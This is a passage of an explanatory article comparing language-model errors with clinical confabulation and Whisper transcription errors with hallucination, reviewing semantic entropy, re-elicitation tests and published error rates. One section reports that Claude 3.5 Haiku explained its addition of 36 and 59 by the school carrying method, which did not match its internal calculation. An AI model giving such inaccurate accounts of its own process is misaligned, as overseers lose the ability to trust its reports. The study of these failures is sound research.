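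Moscovitch's patient in Toronto confabulated about half-familiar places but not about unfamiliar ones. The model behaved in a surprisingly similar way, declining to answer about Batson but inventing an answer about Karpathy. Healthy people also mistake familiarity for knowledge, so the pattern is not specific to brain damage. The comparison rests on informal tests of one patient and a handful of prompts.

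Another difference is that Moscovitch's check applies to a memory that a search has already found, whereas the familiarity features respond to the name in the question before the model has produced any answer. This response is more like a feeling of knowing, the sense that one could recognise an answer, than a check of the answer itself. The circuit that Lindsey and colleagues describe has no step that compares the ImageNet paper with its list of authors.

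Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature that resembles doubt more closely. Its activity before the model answered helped predict whether the answer would be wrong, with a score of 73.2 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The model gave these wrong answers despite some internal sign of uncertainty, which makes it more like a person guessing than a patient convinced of the answer.

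Neither kind of signal measures only what a model can answer. An August 2025 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that role-playing as a child made a model's "I don't know" feature more active, although the model could normally answer the question.

The origin of the failure also differs. Patients who confabulate have usually lost a check that worked before their illness. Claude 3.5 Haiku was built from a pretrained model that gave plausible answers such as "Pickleball", and its developers later added an imperfect check that leads it to decline some questions.

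### An explanation that does not match the calculation

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The network followed two paths at the same time. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, applying what was in effect a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

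When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method that schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1 and then add the tens. This method correctly gives 95, but the researchers found no sign that the network had used it. They suggest that the model learned separately to add and to explain addition. The training text contains many explanations by people who carried the 1, but none describes what happens inside this network.

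The model got the sum right, so it was not missing any fact about the sum. It lacked access to its own calculation, and nothing led it to decline the question. The familiarity features would not have helped, because addition is a familiar subject.

The error therefore fits the broad sense of confabulation quite well. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, the model explained a process it could not observe. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such cases rely on common ideas about why someone would act that way. The model's account of carrying the 1 is likewise the usual explanation of how people add two numbers, and it would sound just as convincing if it were true.

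The model's explanation resembles the shoppers' explanations more closely than an invented reference resembles a false memory, because researchers could compare the model's explanation with at least part of the process it was supposed to describe. Hirstein's condition that the speaker should know better is still hard to apply, because it is unclear what would make it true of a model that has never been able to observe its own arithmetic.

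## Two tests for confabulation in language models that disagree

Researchers studied familiarity signals and stored facts by looking inside a model or comparing its answers with its likely training text. Most users can do neither, so two groups have proposed ways to recognise a confabulation from a model's answers alone. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues call a wrong answer a confabulation when it is arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the software's random draws. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues reserve the word for a confident error that no equivalent wording or sampling setting corrects. Yarin Gal, a computer scientist at Oxford, co-wrote both papers, but an error that counts as a confabulation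 under one definition often does not under the other.

### How semantic entropy works

To find arbitrary answers, Farquhar and colleagues needed to measure how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Comparing the exact words would not do, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are all the same answer. Their measure, semantic entropy, takes three steps:

1. **Sample.** Ask the model the same question ten times, changing only the random seed.
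2. **Cluster.** Have a second language model compare the answers, and group two answers together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other. The comparison takes the question into account, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together.
3. **Compute the entropy.** Work out how evenly the answers are spread over the clusters.

In its simplest form, the calculation is

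$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the answers in cluster $c$. (Another version uses the probabilities that the model gave to its own words, and performs about equally well.) Suppose that five of ten answers have one meaning, three have another and two have a third. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322, which is about 1.03 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0.

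| Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy in nats |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 5, 3 and 2 | 1.03 |
| All different | 2.30 |

The calculation doesn't use the correct answer. A split of 5, 3 and 2 scores 1.03 whether the correct answer is the most common one, the least common one or missing. Semantic entropy therefore measures only whether answers are arbitrary, so someone still has to check whether they are wrong.

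The clustering step can also go wrong. The researchers asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave only the year. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put the two kinds of answer in separate clusters and treated a consistent model as uncertain.

### The 2024 result

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with five sets of questions. They scored it by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for naive entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers. A classifier trained on the models' internal states scored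 0.687.

These models are old, and the researchers withheld the passages that accompany some of the questions because the models made too few errors when given the passages. Nobody had labelled which wrong answers were confabulations, so the scores measure how well the method finds wrong answers of any kind. Farquhar and colleagues infer that confabulations are a major type of error, because a method that should find only confabulations did better than one that could also learn to spot other errors. That inference is reasonable for the models they tested, but it depends on how often those models' answers varied.

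*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues developed in 2024 to reduce the computation needed. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) uses semantic entropy to decide when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. In one example, a very small Qwen model answered "D" to a multiple-choice question, assigning each token a probability close to 1. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, an entropy of 1.922 bits. This was above the threshold of 1.343 bits, so the system passed the question to a larger Qwen model, which correctly answered B.

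### Errors that do not vary

Semantic entropy cannot find an error that the model repeats every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected such errors by sampling 15 more answers to each question and keeping the cases where all 15 repeated the original mistake. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored 0.82–0.92 on errors that varied and only 0.36–0.54 on errors that did not. The low scores follow almost directly from how the researchers chose the errors. A constant wrong answer has an entropy of about zero, while correct answers sometimes vary a little, so the wrong answers can look more certain.

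In their comparison of model sizes, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied than smaller ones, but about as many constant errors, or slightly more. If this pattern continues, Farquhar's definition will cover a shrinking share of errors.

Common misconceptions pose the same problem. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a graduate-level science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Students in a computer science course ran those trials with their own prompts and did not record the exact model version, but Ding found the same overconfidence in a smaller, controlled rerun.

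How much a model's answers vary also depends on its training. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports that for 40% of TruthfulQA questions, all ten sampled answers had the same meaning. For Qwen3-14B, the share was 1% after pretraining and 28.5% in the version trained to follow instructions.

Reasoning has a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. The models made fewer errors with reasoning on, but in all ten comparisons the probability that two wrong answers to the same question would match was higher. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. An error that varies with reasoning off may therefore be constant with it on. It would then no longer count as a confabulation under Farquhar and colleagues' definition, even though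 the answer is just as wrong and the model's weights have not changed.

A model that gives the same answer each time it is asked a question may still change that answer when the question is presented differently. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions in different formats. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, overall accuracy hardly changed between formats, but the models chose different answers to more than half of the questions. One question asked how to treat a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, with the options listed in different orders. One version of Llama 3 changed its choice with the order, while another always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, instead of the correct answer, amoxicillin.

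Ganesh and colleagues note that some researchers call the variable errors confabulations and treat persistent ones as a separate category. They call the variable errors "randomness" instead, to avoid describing software as if it were a person. Kim's group makes a similar distinction but uses "confabulation" for the persistent errors.

### The re-elicitation test

Kim and colleagues begin with a question that a model has failed to answer correctly. They ask it again in equivalent ways that add no hints, and label the question by the results:

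| Label | Any correct answer? | Any admission of uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | Yes | Makes no difference |
| Expressed uncertainty | No | Yes |
| Confabulation | No | No |

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations under this scheme, because an answer such as "I don't know" warns the reader. Farquhar's group did not make this distinction. When they tested GPT-4 on biographies, they assigned the maximum uncertainty to any question if more than half of its answers contained words such as "unknown".

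The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. Kim and colleagues use the term for an LLM that gets a question wrong despite being able to answer it. The parallel is loose because the Moses question contains a mistake that people overlook, while the questions in the study had correct answers.

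The researchers used two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and short factual questions from the collections TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They prepared 30 paraphrases of each question, three instructions about the form of the answer and five sampling settings, or 450 combinations in all. In a second version of the test, they added a fourth instruction, which told the model to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain. They found that about ten paraphrases were enough for fairly stable labels. With ten, the errors divided as follows:

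| Label | Without the invitation to say "I don't know" | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Semantic illusion | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.02 | 0.32 |

The paper's most striking result is the fall in confabulations from 0.36 to 0.04 of errors, which suggests that these models seldom persist in an error once they have an easy way to decline. But the labels make the change look somewhat larger than it is, because a single "I don't know" moves a question out of the confabulation category, even if the model confidently gave a wrong answer to the original question and to every other version. A user who saw only the original answer would have had no warning, yet the scheme would not count it as a hallucination. The shares also come from a filtered set of questions and may differ in ordinary use.

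The semantic illusion label has a similar weakness, because it requires only one correct answer. Kim and colleagues take a correct answer as evidence that the model can access the relevant knowledge, but it may be a lucky guess. A model with a 5% chance of being right on each independent guess has a 40% chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts and a 79% chance in 30. Lucky guesses are less likely when a question has thousands of possible answers. Even so, the typical semantic illusion was far from secure knowledge, with a median share of correct answers over 30 paraphrases of 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama.

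Adding paraphrases can change an error's classification from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse. Kim and colleagues therefore describe their confabulation rate as an upper limit on how often a model lacks access to the knowledge it needs.

### Fourteen methods, tested by type of error

Kim and colleagues then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Each method received only the original questions, without the paraphrases or the labels. The 14 did not include semantic entropy, although they included SelfCheckGPT, which also compares repeated answers. The averages for the methods that rely on a model's uncertainty, without the invitation to say "I don't know", were:

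| Measure | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination score, from 0 to 1 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Errors missed | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Detected errors corrected | 4% | 30% | 0% |

The methods gave their highest scores to answers in the third category, which are not hallucinations by the paper's definition. A method could therefore seem good at finding hallucinations when it mostly finds questions on which the model's answers already express doubt. The methods missed half of the few confabulations that remained with the invitation. But the individual methods differed so widely that small gaps between these averages mean little.

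The difference in correction is much clearer. Methods that supply outside information corrected about 20% of the confabulations they detected, more than other methods did, but they too corrected more semantic illusions than confabulations.

Part of this difference comes from the definitions. A semantic illusion is an error that some small change corrects, so it is unsurprising that other small changes correct it too. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods did not use the paraphrases and that the difference also appears with methods that do not rephrase anything. Their reply answers the objection that the result is strictly circular. But almost any method can probably correct a model's error more easily when the model sometimes answers the question correctly, whether or not the two labels mark errors with different causes.

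### What hallucination researchers measure

The same paper examined how other researchers use the word "hallucination". Kim and colleagues collected 91 papers on text-based systems with the word in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. They classified the definitions as follows:

| Definition of hallucination | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Any factual error | 40% |
| A confident or plausible error | 35% |
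| Output unfaithful to a given source | 21% |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4% |

Only 23% of the papers treated detecting hallucinations as different from estimating uncertainty. In 15%, the researchers concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, and in most of those cases (11% of all the papers) they had not checked whether rewording the question would fix the error.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before showing them the new labels. Twenty-three thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four reported doing so in their own work. When asked which features matter most for classifying hallucinations, 19 chose the one about whether the model lacks the knowledge or misapplies it. The survey is small, but it suggests that many researchers want the distinction the re-elicitation test is meant to draw. It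 does not show that they would call one side of it "confabulation".

### Three cases

Suppose someone puts a question to a model many times, with different seeds and equivalent wordings, and the model never admits uncertainty. The two definitions apply to its wrong answers as follows:

| The model's answers | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vary, and are sometimes right | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
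| Vary, and are never right | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Are always the same wrong answer | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

The question about the cancer drug sotorasib belongs in the first row because the model sometimes named the right protein and sometimes the wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues use it as their main example of confabulation, but it doesn't count as one under the newer definition. They also attribute confabulations to "a lack of LLM knowledge", which fits this example badly because a model that often names the right protein has probably stored something about it.

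The three wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai are probably an example of the second row, although three attempts are too few to apply either test properly. The definitions agree here, and the idea of a gap in knowledge is most convincing here because a model that never learned the date can only guess.

A firmly learned misconception belongs in the third row. Kim and colleagues would count it as a confabulation, although they suggest that confabulations come from absent or inaccessible knowledge. The re-elicitation test cannot distinguish a model that has learned something false from one that has learned nothing.

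An error can also meet neither definition of confabulation. A model might give the same wrong answer every time to one wording of a question and the right answer to another. Farquhar's group would consider this error too constant to be a confabulation, and Kim's group would call it a semantic illusion. Some of the failures that Calderon and colleagues found, in which models could answer a question in one direction but not in reverse, may be examples.

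### Which definition is nearer the clinical one?

Under the clinical definition of confabulation, a false account may change from one telling to the next or stay the same. Kopelman describes a patient, C, who gave both kinds of answer. On admission to hospital in the early 2000s, C named Richard Nixon as the American president, and in an interview he named Jimmy Carter. But he gave the year as 1976 both on admission and in a later test. His answers about the president resemble the second row of the table and his answers about the year resemble the third, yet Kopelman counts them all as part of the same disorder.

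Nearly all of C's answers came from the 1970s or early 1980s, so "arbitrary" does not describe them well. The patients Dalla Barba and La Corte describe likewise fell back on old habits. An LLM's variable errors, like the patients', come from a limited range of plausible answers. In the sotorasib example, the wrong protein is a real one closely related to the right one.

*Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes patients as having a "great feeling of rightness" and strongly resisting correction. Kim and colleagues' newer definition comes closer to this confidence than a definition based on variation, which could include guesses, because it excludes admissions of uncertainty. But their re-elicitation test rephrases the question without challenging the answer, and Moscovitch's patient HW told his adoption story only after the interviewer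 questioned his first claim.

The newer definition handles causes less well. In Schnider's theory, the patient still has the memory, and in Moscovitch's account, a better cue might retrieve the right one. If a differently worded question later led the patient to the truth, a clinician would still call the earlier false answer a confabulation, but Kim and colleagues would have to call the equivalent error in a model a semantic illusion.

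Farquhar's definition therefore comes slightly closer to the clinical one in the errors it covers. As clinicians would, it includes errors that a model makes only some of the time and excludes misconceptions. Its main mistake is to exclude constant errors, such as C's belief about the year. But the match is partly accidental, because the clinical definition doesn't depend on whether answers vary.

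### Test answers written from incomplete memory

Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, starts with false answers written by a person, whereas both other groups look for a pattern in a model's output that could be called confabulation. To build test data, he had a non-expert answer questions from memory and paired each false answer with a correct one of similar length. He calls this way of producing false answers "provoked confabulation", after the clinical term. The data contains 212 pairs in nine fields, including medicine, finance and programming. For example, the non-expert described the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 as a way of correcting badly folded proteins, but it cuts DNA.

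Marín then tested whether software could pick out the false answers. The software turned each text into a vector and chose the answer whose vector was closer to the question's. Random guessing would be right half the time. With four ways of computing the vectors, the software was right for 69–78% of the pairs. On HaluEval, an older collection for which ChatGPT wrote the false answers, it was right for 88–97%. Marín suggests that the older answers were easier to detect because they carry traces of the instruction to write something false.

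He also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write plausible false answers to the same 212 questions, and the software was right for 73–76% of those pairs, about the same as for the human answers. An instruction to write falsehoods therefore can't alone explain why HaluEval's answers were easier. The questions, or the way HaluEval's creators used ChatGPT, may matter more.

All 212 false answers came from one English-speaking writer, so they may reflect that person's vocabulary and willingness to invent details. Marín acknowledges this and presents the collection as a starting point for others to extend. Even with more writers, the answers would still differ from clinical confabulation, because someone who agrees to answer questions beyond their knowledge presumably knows that many of the answers are guesses.

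## The argument that speech-recognition errors are closer to hallucinations

A chatbot's answer often comes with nothing to check it against, whereas a transcript comes with a recording. This makes the other half of the article's comparison easier to test. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. A speech recogniser receives a signal, and its output should match that signal.
2. It sometimes produces words that correspond to nothing in the signal.
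3. This happens more often when the signal is weak or absent.
4. People who hallucinate also report things that their senses did not supply, so the error works like a false perception.

The idea is older than the article. In October 2024, a reader of the linguistics blog Language Log commented on the post *Psychotic Whisper* that "hallucination" seemed apt for a system that turns wordless background noise into words, and that "confabulation" would better describe the "bogus facts" of LLMs. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) also likens speech-recognition errors to perceptual experiences without a stimulus.

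### Invented text, mishearing and omission

The usual measure of a recogniser's accuracy, the word error rate, combines errors that the argument has to keep apart. Software lines up the transcript with a correct one and counts the words that the recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). It then divides by the number of words spoken (N):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

For the recording "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper's April transcript had "take" for "pick" and "add" for "peanut", followed by nine words about a mixing bowl. The word error rate is (2 + 0 + 9)/6, or 183%. The two substitutions are probably mishearings, and only the nine insertions are invented text, but the rate counts both kinds of error equally. For a silent recording, the rate is undefined because there are no spoken words to divide by.

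| Error | What the speaker said | Transcript | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishearing | "orchestra violins" | "orchestra violence" | Illusion |
| Expected word replaces the real one | "white lice" | "white rice" | Illusion, with a strong expectation |
| Omission | A phrase | Nothing | Failing to hear |
| Invention | Nothing | "Thank you for watching!" | Hallucination |

Only the last row supports the argument. The "violence" example comes from Koenecke and colleagues, who point out that a reader can easily guess what the speaker said. Readers usually can't do that with an invented sentence.

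Some errors are hard to classify. Atwany and colleagues describe a recogniser that transcribed a remark about having had asthma as "What about Erasmus?" They class this as a hallucination, but "asthma" and "Erasmus" sound somewhat alike, so it could equally be a bad mishearing.

### Invented sentences in recorded interviews

Koenecke and colleagues took their recordings from AphasiaBank, an archive of interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut nearly 40 hours of speech from 437 people into 13,140 segments, each about one sentence long, and ran them through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Software then picked out segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more text than the speaker had said. The researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4% of the total.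 The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others.

Like semantic entropy, the method misses invented text that a system repeats in every run, so the true rate was probably higher.

The 187 segments produced 312 transcripts with invented text. Of these, 38% had content that the researchers considered harmful:

| Type of harm | Examples | Share of the 312 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
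| Violence | Killing, sexual innuendo, stereotypes | 19% |
| Inaccurate associations | Made-up names, relatives or illnesses | 13% |
| False authority | A video presenter's phrases, web addresses | 8% |

The link between pauses and invented text is weaker than the study's summary suggests. Recordings of people with aphasia were 41% non-speech on average, compared with 15% for the other speakers, and they also had more invented text. But within each group, the non-speech share was only slightly higher in segments with invented text than in those without, at 42.4% against 40.6% for speakers with aphasia and 16.2% against 15.4% for the rest.

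Pauses still had an effect in a statistical model that accounted for age, education and other characteristics. Raising the non-speech share from 15% to 41% increased the estimated odds of an invention by about 28%, and ten extra spoken words increased them by about 75%. The word-count result fits poorly with the idea that weak signals cause the errors, because more words mean more signal. However, a longer segment also gives Whisper more opportunities to make errors.

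When the researchers ran the 187 segments through Whisper again in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. In the spring, 312 of the 374 transcripts of these segments had contained invented text, so chance alone would not explain the fall. Koenecke and colleagues attribute it to updates to Whisper. They also tried the segments on products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, found no comparable inventions, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. However, the comparison was biased against Whisper because they had chosen segments on which it had failed.

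### Why reported rates run from 1% to 100%

That October, Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported much higher figures from people who used Whisper in their work, in the Associated Press article *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*. (Schellmann also co-wrote the study by Koenecke and colleagues.) A researcher studying public meetings had found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected. An engineer had found it in about half of more than 100 hours of transcripts, and another developer in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts.

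These people counted transcripts or hours, whereas Koenecke and colleagues counted sentences. If each sentence independently has a 1.4% chance of containing invented text, the chance that a 100-sentence transcript has none is .986<sup>100</sup>, or about 24%. Language Log does the same calculation with a 1% rate and gets 37%. For eight in ten transcripts to contain invented text, each would need about 114 sentences. At the study's average of 10 seconds per segment, that is 19 minutes, and public meetings usually last longer. The figures are therefore compatible, although inventions probably cluster in noisy recordings, which would leave more of the other transcripts clean. The people interviewed may also have used looser definitions.

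Cutting recordings into sentences lowers the rate too, because it removes long stretches without speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* searched 8,000 clips from each of several collections for words transcribed where nobody was speaking and for long runs of a repeated token. It found such errors in 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, which consists of podcasts and YouTube videos cut to the speech, and in 54.7% of those from AudioSet, a collection of uncut YouTube clips.

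Tests on audio without speech give the highest rates of invented text. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 8,732 short clips of city sounds, such as air conditioners and street music, and it produced text for 99.97% of them. Most of this text was very short. For 55% of the clips it was the single word "so", and only 8.5% of the invented texts were longer than five tokens.

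Output that contains only a full stop can count as a hallucination, so *AURA* (2026) gives one rate for any output and another for output that still contains text after punctuation is removed. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* attributes more than tenfold differences between published rates to whether punctuation alone is counted, but in its own test of large-v3 on room tone, the rate was 100% for any output and 61.9% for output with text.

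Other studies of large-v3 report results in between. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured 86.88% on non-speech audio in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, and *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* cites an earlier result of 40.3%.

| Source | Recordings | What counts | Rate |
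|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Single spoken sentences | Invented text that changed between runs | 1.4% |
| A researcher interviewed by Burke and Schellmann | Public meetings | Transcripts with any invention | About 80% |
| *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* | 42 clips of room tone | Any word | 61.9% |
| *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* | 4,421 real-world clips without a voice | Any word | 99.9% |
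| Wang and colleagues | 8,732 clips of city sounds | Any text | 99.97% |

Some of the remaining differences probably come from the software around the network. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* ran Whisper without the procedure that retries a doubtful transcript with more randomness. It points out that vLLM, a program many companies use to run such models, also lacks Whisper's no-speech threshold. The paper's figures therefore describe the network more than the complete system OpenAI released.

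Newer recognisers from companies other than OpenAI also invent text, though to a lesser extent. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of a set of noise recordings, and FunASR for 29.3%. The paper's own system, trained to account for uncertainty in the signal, did so for 4.5%.

### Which parts of Whisper produce the text

Whisper's decoder predicts the next piece of text using components called attention heads. Self-attention heads use the text so far, and cross-attention heads use the encoded audio. Whisper large-v3 has 32 decoder layers, with 20 heads of each kind per layer.

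Wang and colleagues switched off the self-attention heads by number, apparently in every layer at once. With heads 1, 6 and 11 off, the share of city-sound clips that produced text fell from 99.97% to 24.1%, but the word error rate on clearly read speech rose from 2.12% to 3.57%. They then restored the heads and retrained only those three on noise paired with empty transcripts. This cut the share to 15.5% and kept the word error rate close to its original level, at 2.19%. Retraining the whole decoder in the same way nearly eliminated text over noise, but raised the word error rate on speech to 100%.

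The result suggests that the inventions depend heavily on the part of the decoder that handles text. But the heads do not contribute independently, because switching off heads 1 and 11 together helped less than switching off head 1 alone.

Whisper's internal states also seem to contain the information it would need to stay silent. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, trained simple classifiers on the decoder's states for 800 recordings, half with speech and half without. In layers 10 to 28, the classifiers distinguished the two every time, although Whisper had produced words for both. But they used the state at the last token, so the transcript itself could have revealed whether the recording contained speech. Aparin and colleagues avoided this problem by using the encoder's states, which are computed before any text is produced, and found that these also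 helped predict which recordings would lead to invented text. When they adjusted those states, the rate of invented text for large-v3 fell from 86.88% to 27.33%.

A missing signal is therefore only part of the explanation. Part of the network detects that nobody is speaking, but this does not reliably stop the decoder from producing text. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error about Karpathy's paper also involved a check that failed to stop an answer, so this kind of failure does not distinguish speech-recognition systems from language models.

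### Hostile content, repetition and weak signals

According to News-Medical, de Boer and her co-authors say that speech recognisers' errors resemble the voices that patients hear, in that both can be hostile or repetitive and tend to occur when the signal is weak. They attribute the hostility and repetition in the machine's errors to its training data.

**Hostile content.** The evidence for this likeness is thin. Violence, innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19% of the transcripts with invented text, and the most common outputs from noise are harmless words such as "so". The violent passages also differ from the voices heard in psychosis, which often accuse, command or insult the person who hears them. In one example, a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that someone "killed a number of people". The addition continues the story and isn't addressed to anyone. The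 article's caveat about training data is plausible here, since the internet transcripts used to train such a model contain plenty of violent narration.

Whisper repeats itself in two ways, and the caveat applies to only one of them. One way is to produce the same stock phrases for many different recordings. On the 4,421 clips without a voice, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched an entry in a list of phrases Whisper is known to invent, which includes "thank you for watching" and the Russian for "to be continued". Such phrases very probably come from subtitles in the training data.

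Whisper can also get stuck in a loop. Glazer and colleagues report that a speaker who says "hey" ten times may get a transcript that repeats it hundreds of times. In its description of large-v3, OpenAI attributes repetitive text to the system's architecture. Glazer and colleagues located much of the cause by altering parts of the decoder on 102 recordings prone to looping. Replacing the cross-attention output of layer 23 with that from a normal recording resolved 76% of the cases, while changes to self-attention had no measurable effect. Altering just one of the decoder's 640 cross-attention heads, in layer 18, reduced repetition by 78.1%.

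The design of the decoder matters too. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* used recordings in which a word or phrase recurs a known number of times. In the worst 5% of cases, a faster version of Whisper with only four decoder layers produced at least 18 times as many repeats as the speaker. The same figure for large-v3 was 1, meaning no extra repeats. Training data may contribute to loops, but these results make it a poor explanation on its own. Nothing similar is known about why hallucinated voices repeat themselves.

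The best-supported likeness between speech-recognition errors and human hallucinations is that both are linked to weak signals. Whisper produces text for most recordings without speech. Atwany and colleagues tested 20 recognisers and found that added noise raised the rate of hallucination. The rate also rose as recordings differed more from the clear audiobook speech used as a baseline, with a correlation of 0.91. In the conditioned-hallucination experiment, voice-hearers differed from other people only when the tone was absent or very faint.

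But weak evidence makes many kinds of error more likely. LLMs recall rare facts less well than common ones, and Moscovitch's patient confabulated about places he knew only partly. Whisper's errors share this feature with confabulation as well as hallucination, so it cannot show that they are closer to hallucination.

### The decoder as a language model

The main objection to the argument is that Whisper's decoder is itself a language model. If it produces text over silence because it has nothing to work from, then Whisper fills gaps just as a chatbot does. OpenAI's own hypothesis would support this objection, since it attributes Whisper's invented text to the way the model combines predicting the next word with transcribing the audio.

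Bayes' rule shows why a weak signal would have this effect:

$$P(\text{text}\mid\text{sound}) \propto P(\text{sound}\mid\text{text}) \times P(\text{text})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a possible transcript explains the sound, and the second is the prior. Some older recognisers used a separate model for each. Whisper estimates the left side directly, so the formula describes the problem it has to solve rather than the steps it takes.

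If the sound is uninformative, every possible text explains it equally well. The first factor is then the same for all of them and cancels out, which leaves

$$P(\text{text}\mid\text{sound}) = P(\text{text})$$

The right side is what a language model estimates without any audio. The table shows an example with made-up numbers, in which the speaker said "lice" but "rice" is 100 times as likely as "lice" in the sentence.

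| Recording | Possible transcripts | Prior odds | Evidence from the sound | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | "rice" against "lice" | 100:1 | 1:1,000 | 1:10 |
| Muffled | "rice" against "lice" | 100:1 | 1:5 | 20:1 |
| Uninformative | "rice" against "lice" | 100:1 | 1:1 | 100:1 |
| Silence, with proper weight | Some words against none | 20:1 | 1:1,000 | 1:50 |
| Silence, with too little weight | Some words against none | 20:1 | 1:2 | 10:1 |

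The last two rows show a limit of the objection. Silence is also evidence, both for a speech recogniser and for a person listening for a voice. When Whisper transcribes silence as a sentence, it must be assigning far too high a prior probability to words, giving the silence too little weight, or both.

Its training could have encouraged the strong expectation. Radford and colleagues included only some of the available segments without speech, which made empty transcripts rarer. They also gave the decoder the preceding part of the transcript, hoping it would learn to use that text "to resolve ambiguous audio".

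An experiment by Glazer and colleagues shows Whisper starting to rely on its prior partway through a sentence. They skipped the last layers of its encoder, so the decoder received a less processed version of the sound from an intermediate layer. One speaker had said "Yes, I need repose" and went on to talk about having been agitated that day. Whisper produced "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". The words "Yes, I need" match the recording, and the rest is a likely continuation.

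*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* provides evidence on whether the fault is only a strong expectation. A version of Whisper that its developers had retrained partly on non-speech audio produced words for 16.7% of the room-tone clips. But it recovered only 41.1% of the phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. The retrained version seems to have learned to expect silence more often without becoming better at detecting it.

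The paper then retrained large-v3 in 33 ways, each with and without synthetic recordings of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. With these recordings, the model produced words over real voice-free audio less often in 31 of the 33 comparisons and recovered spoken phrases more often in 32. In the best version, the rate on room tone fell from 61.9% to 2.4%, and recovery rose to 82.7%. A change in expectation alone would normally improve one and worsen the other, so this version must have made better use of the sound. However, the average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 0.305 to 0.398.

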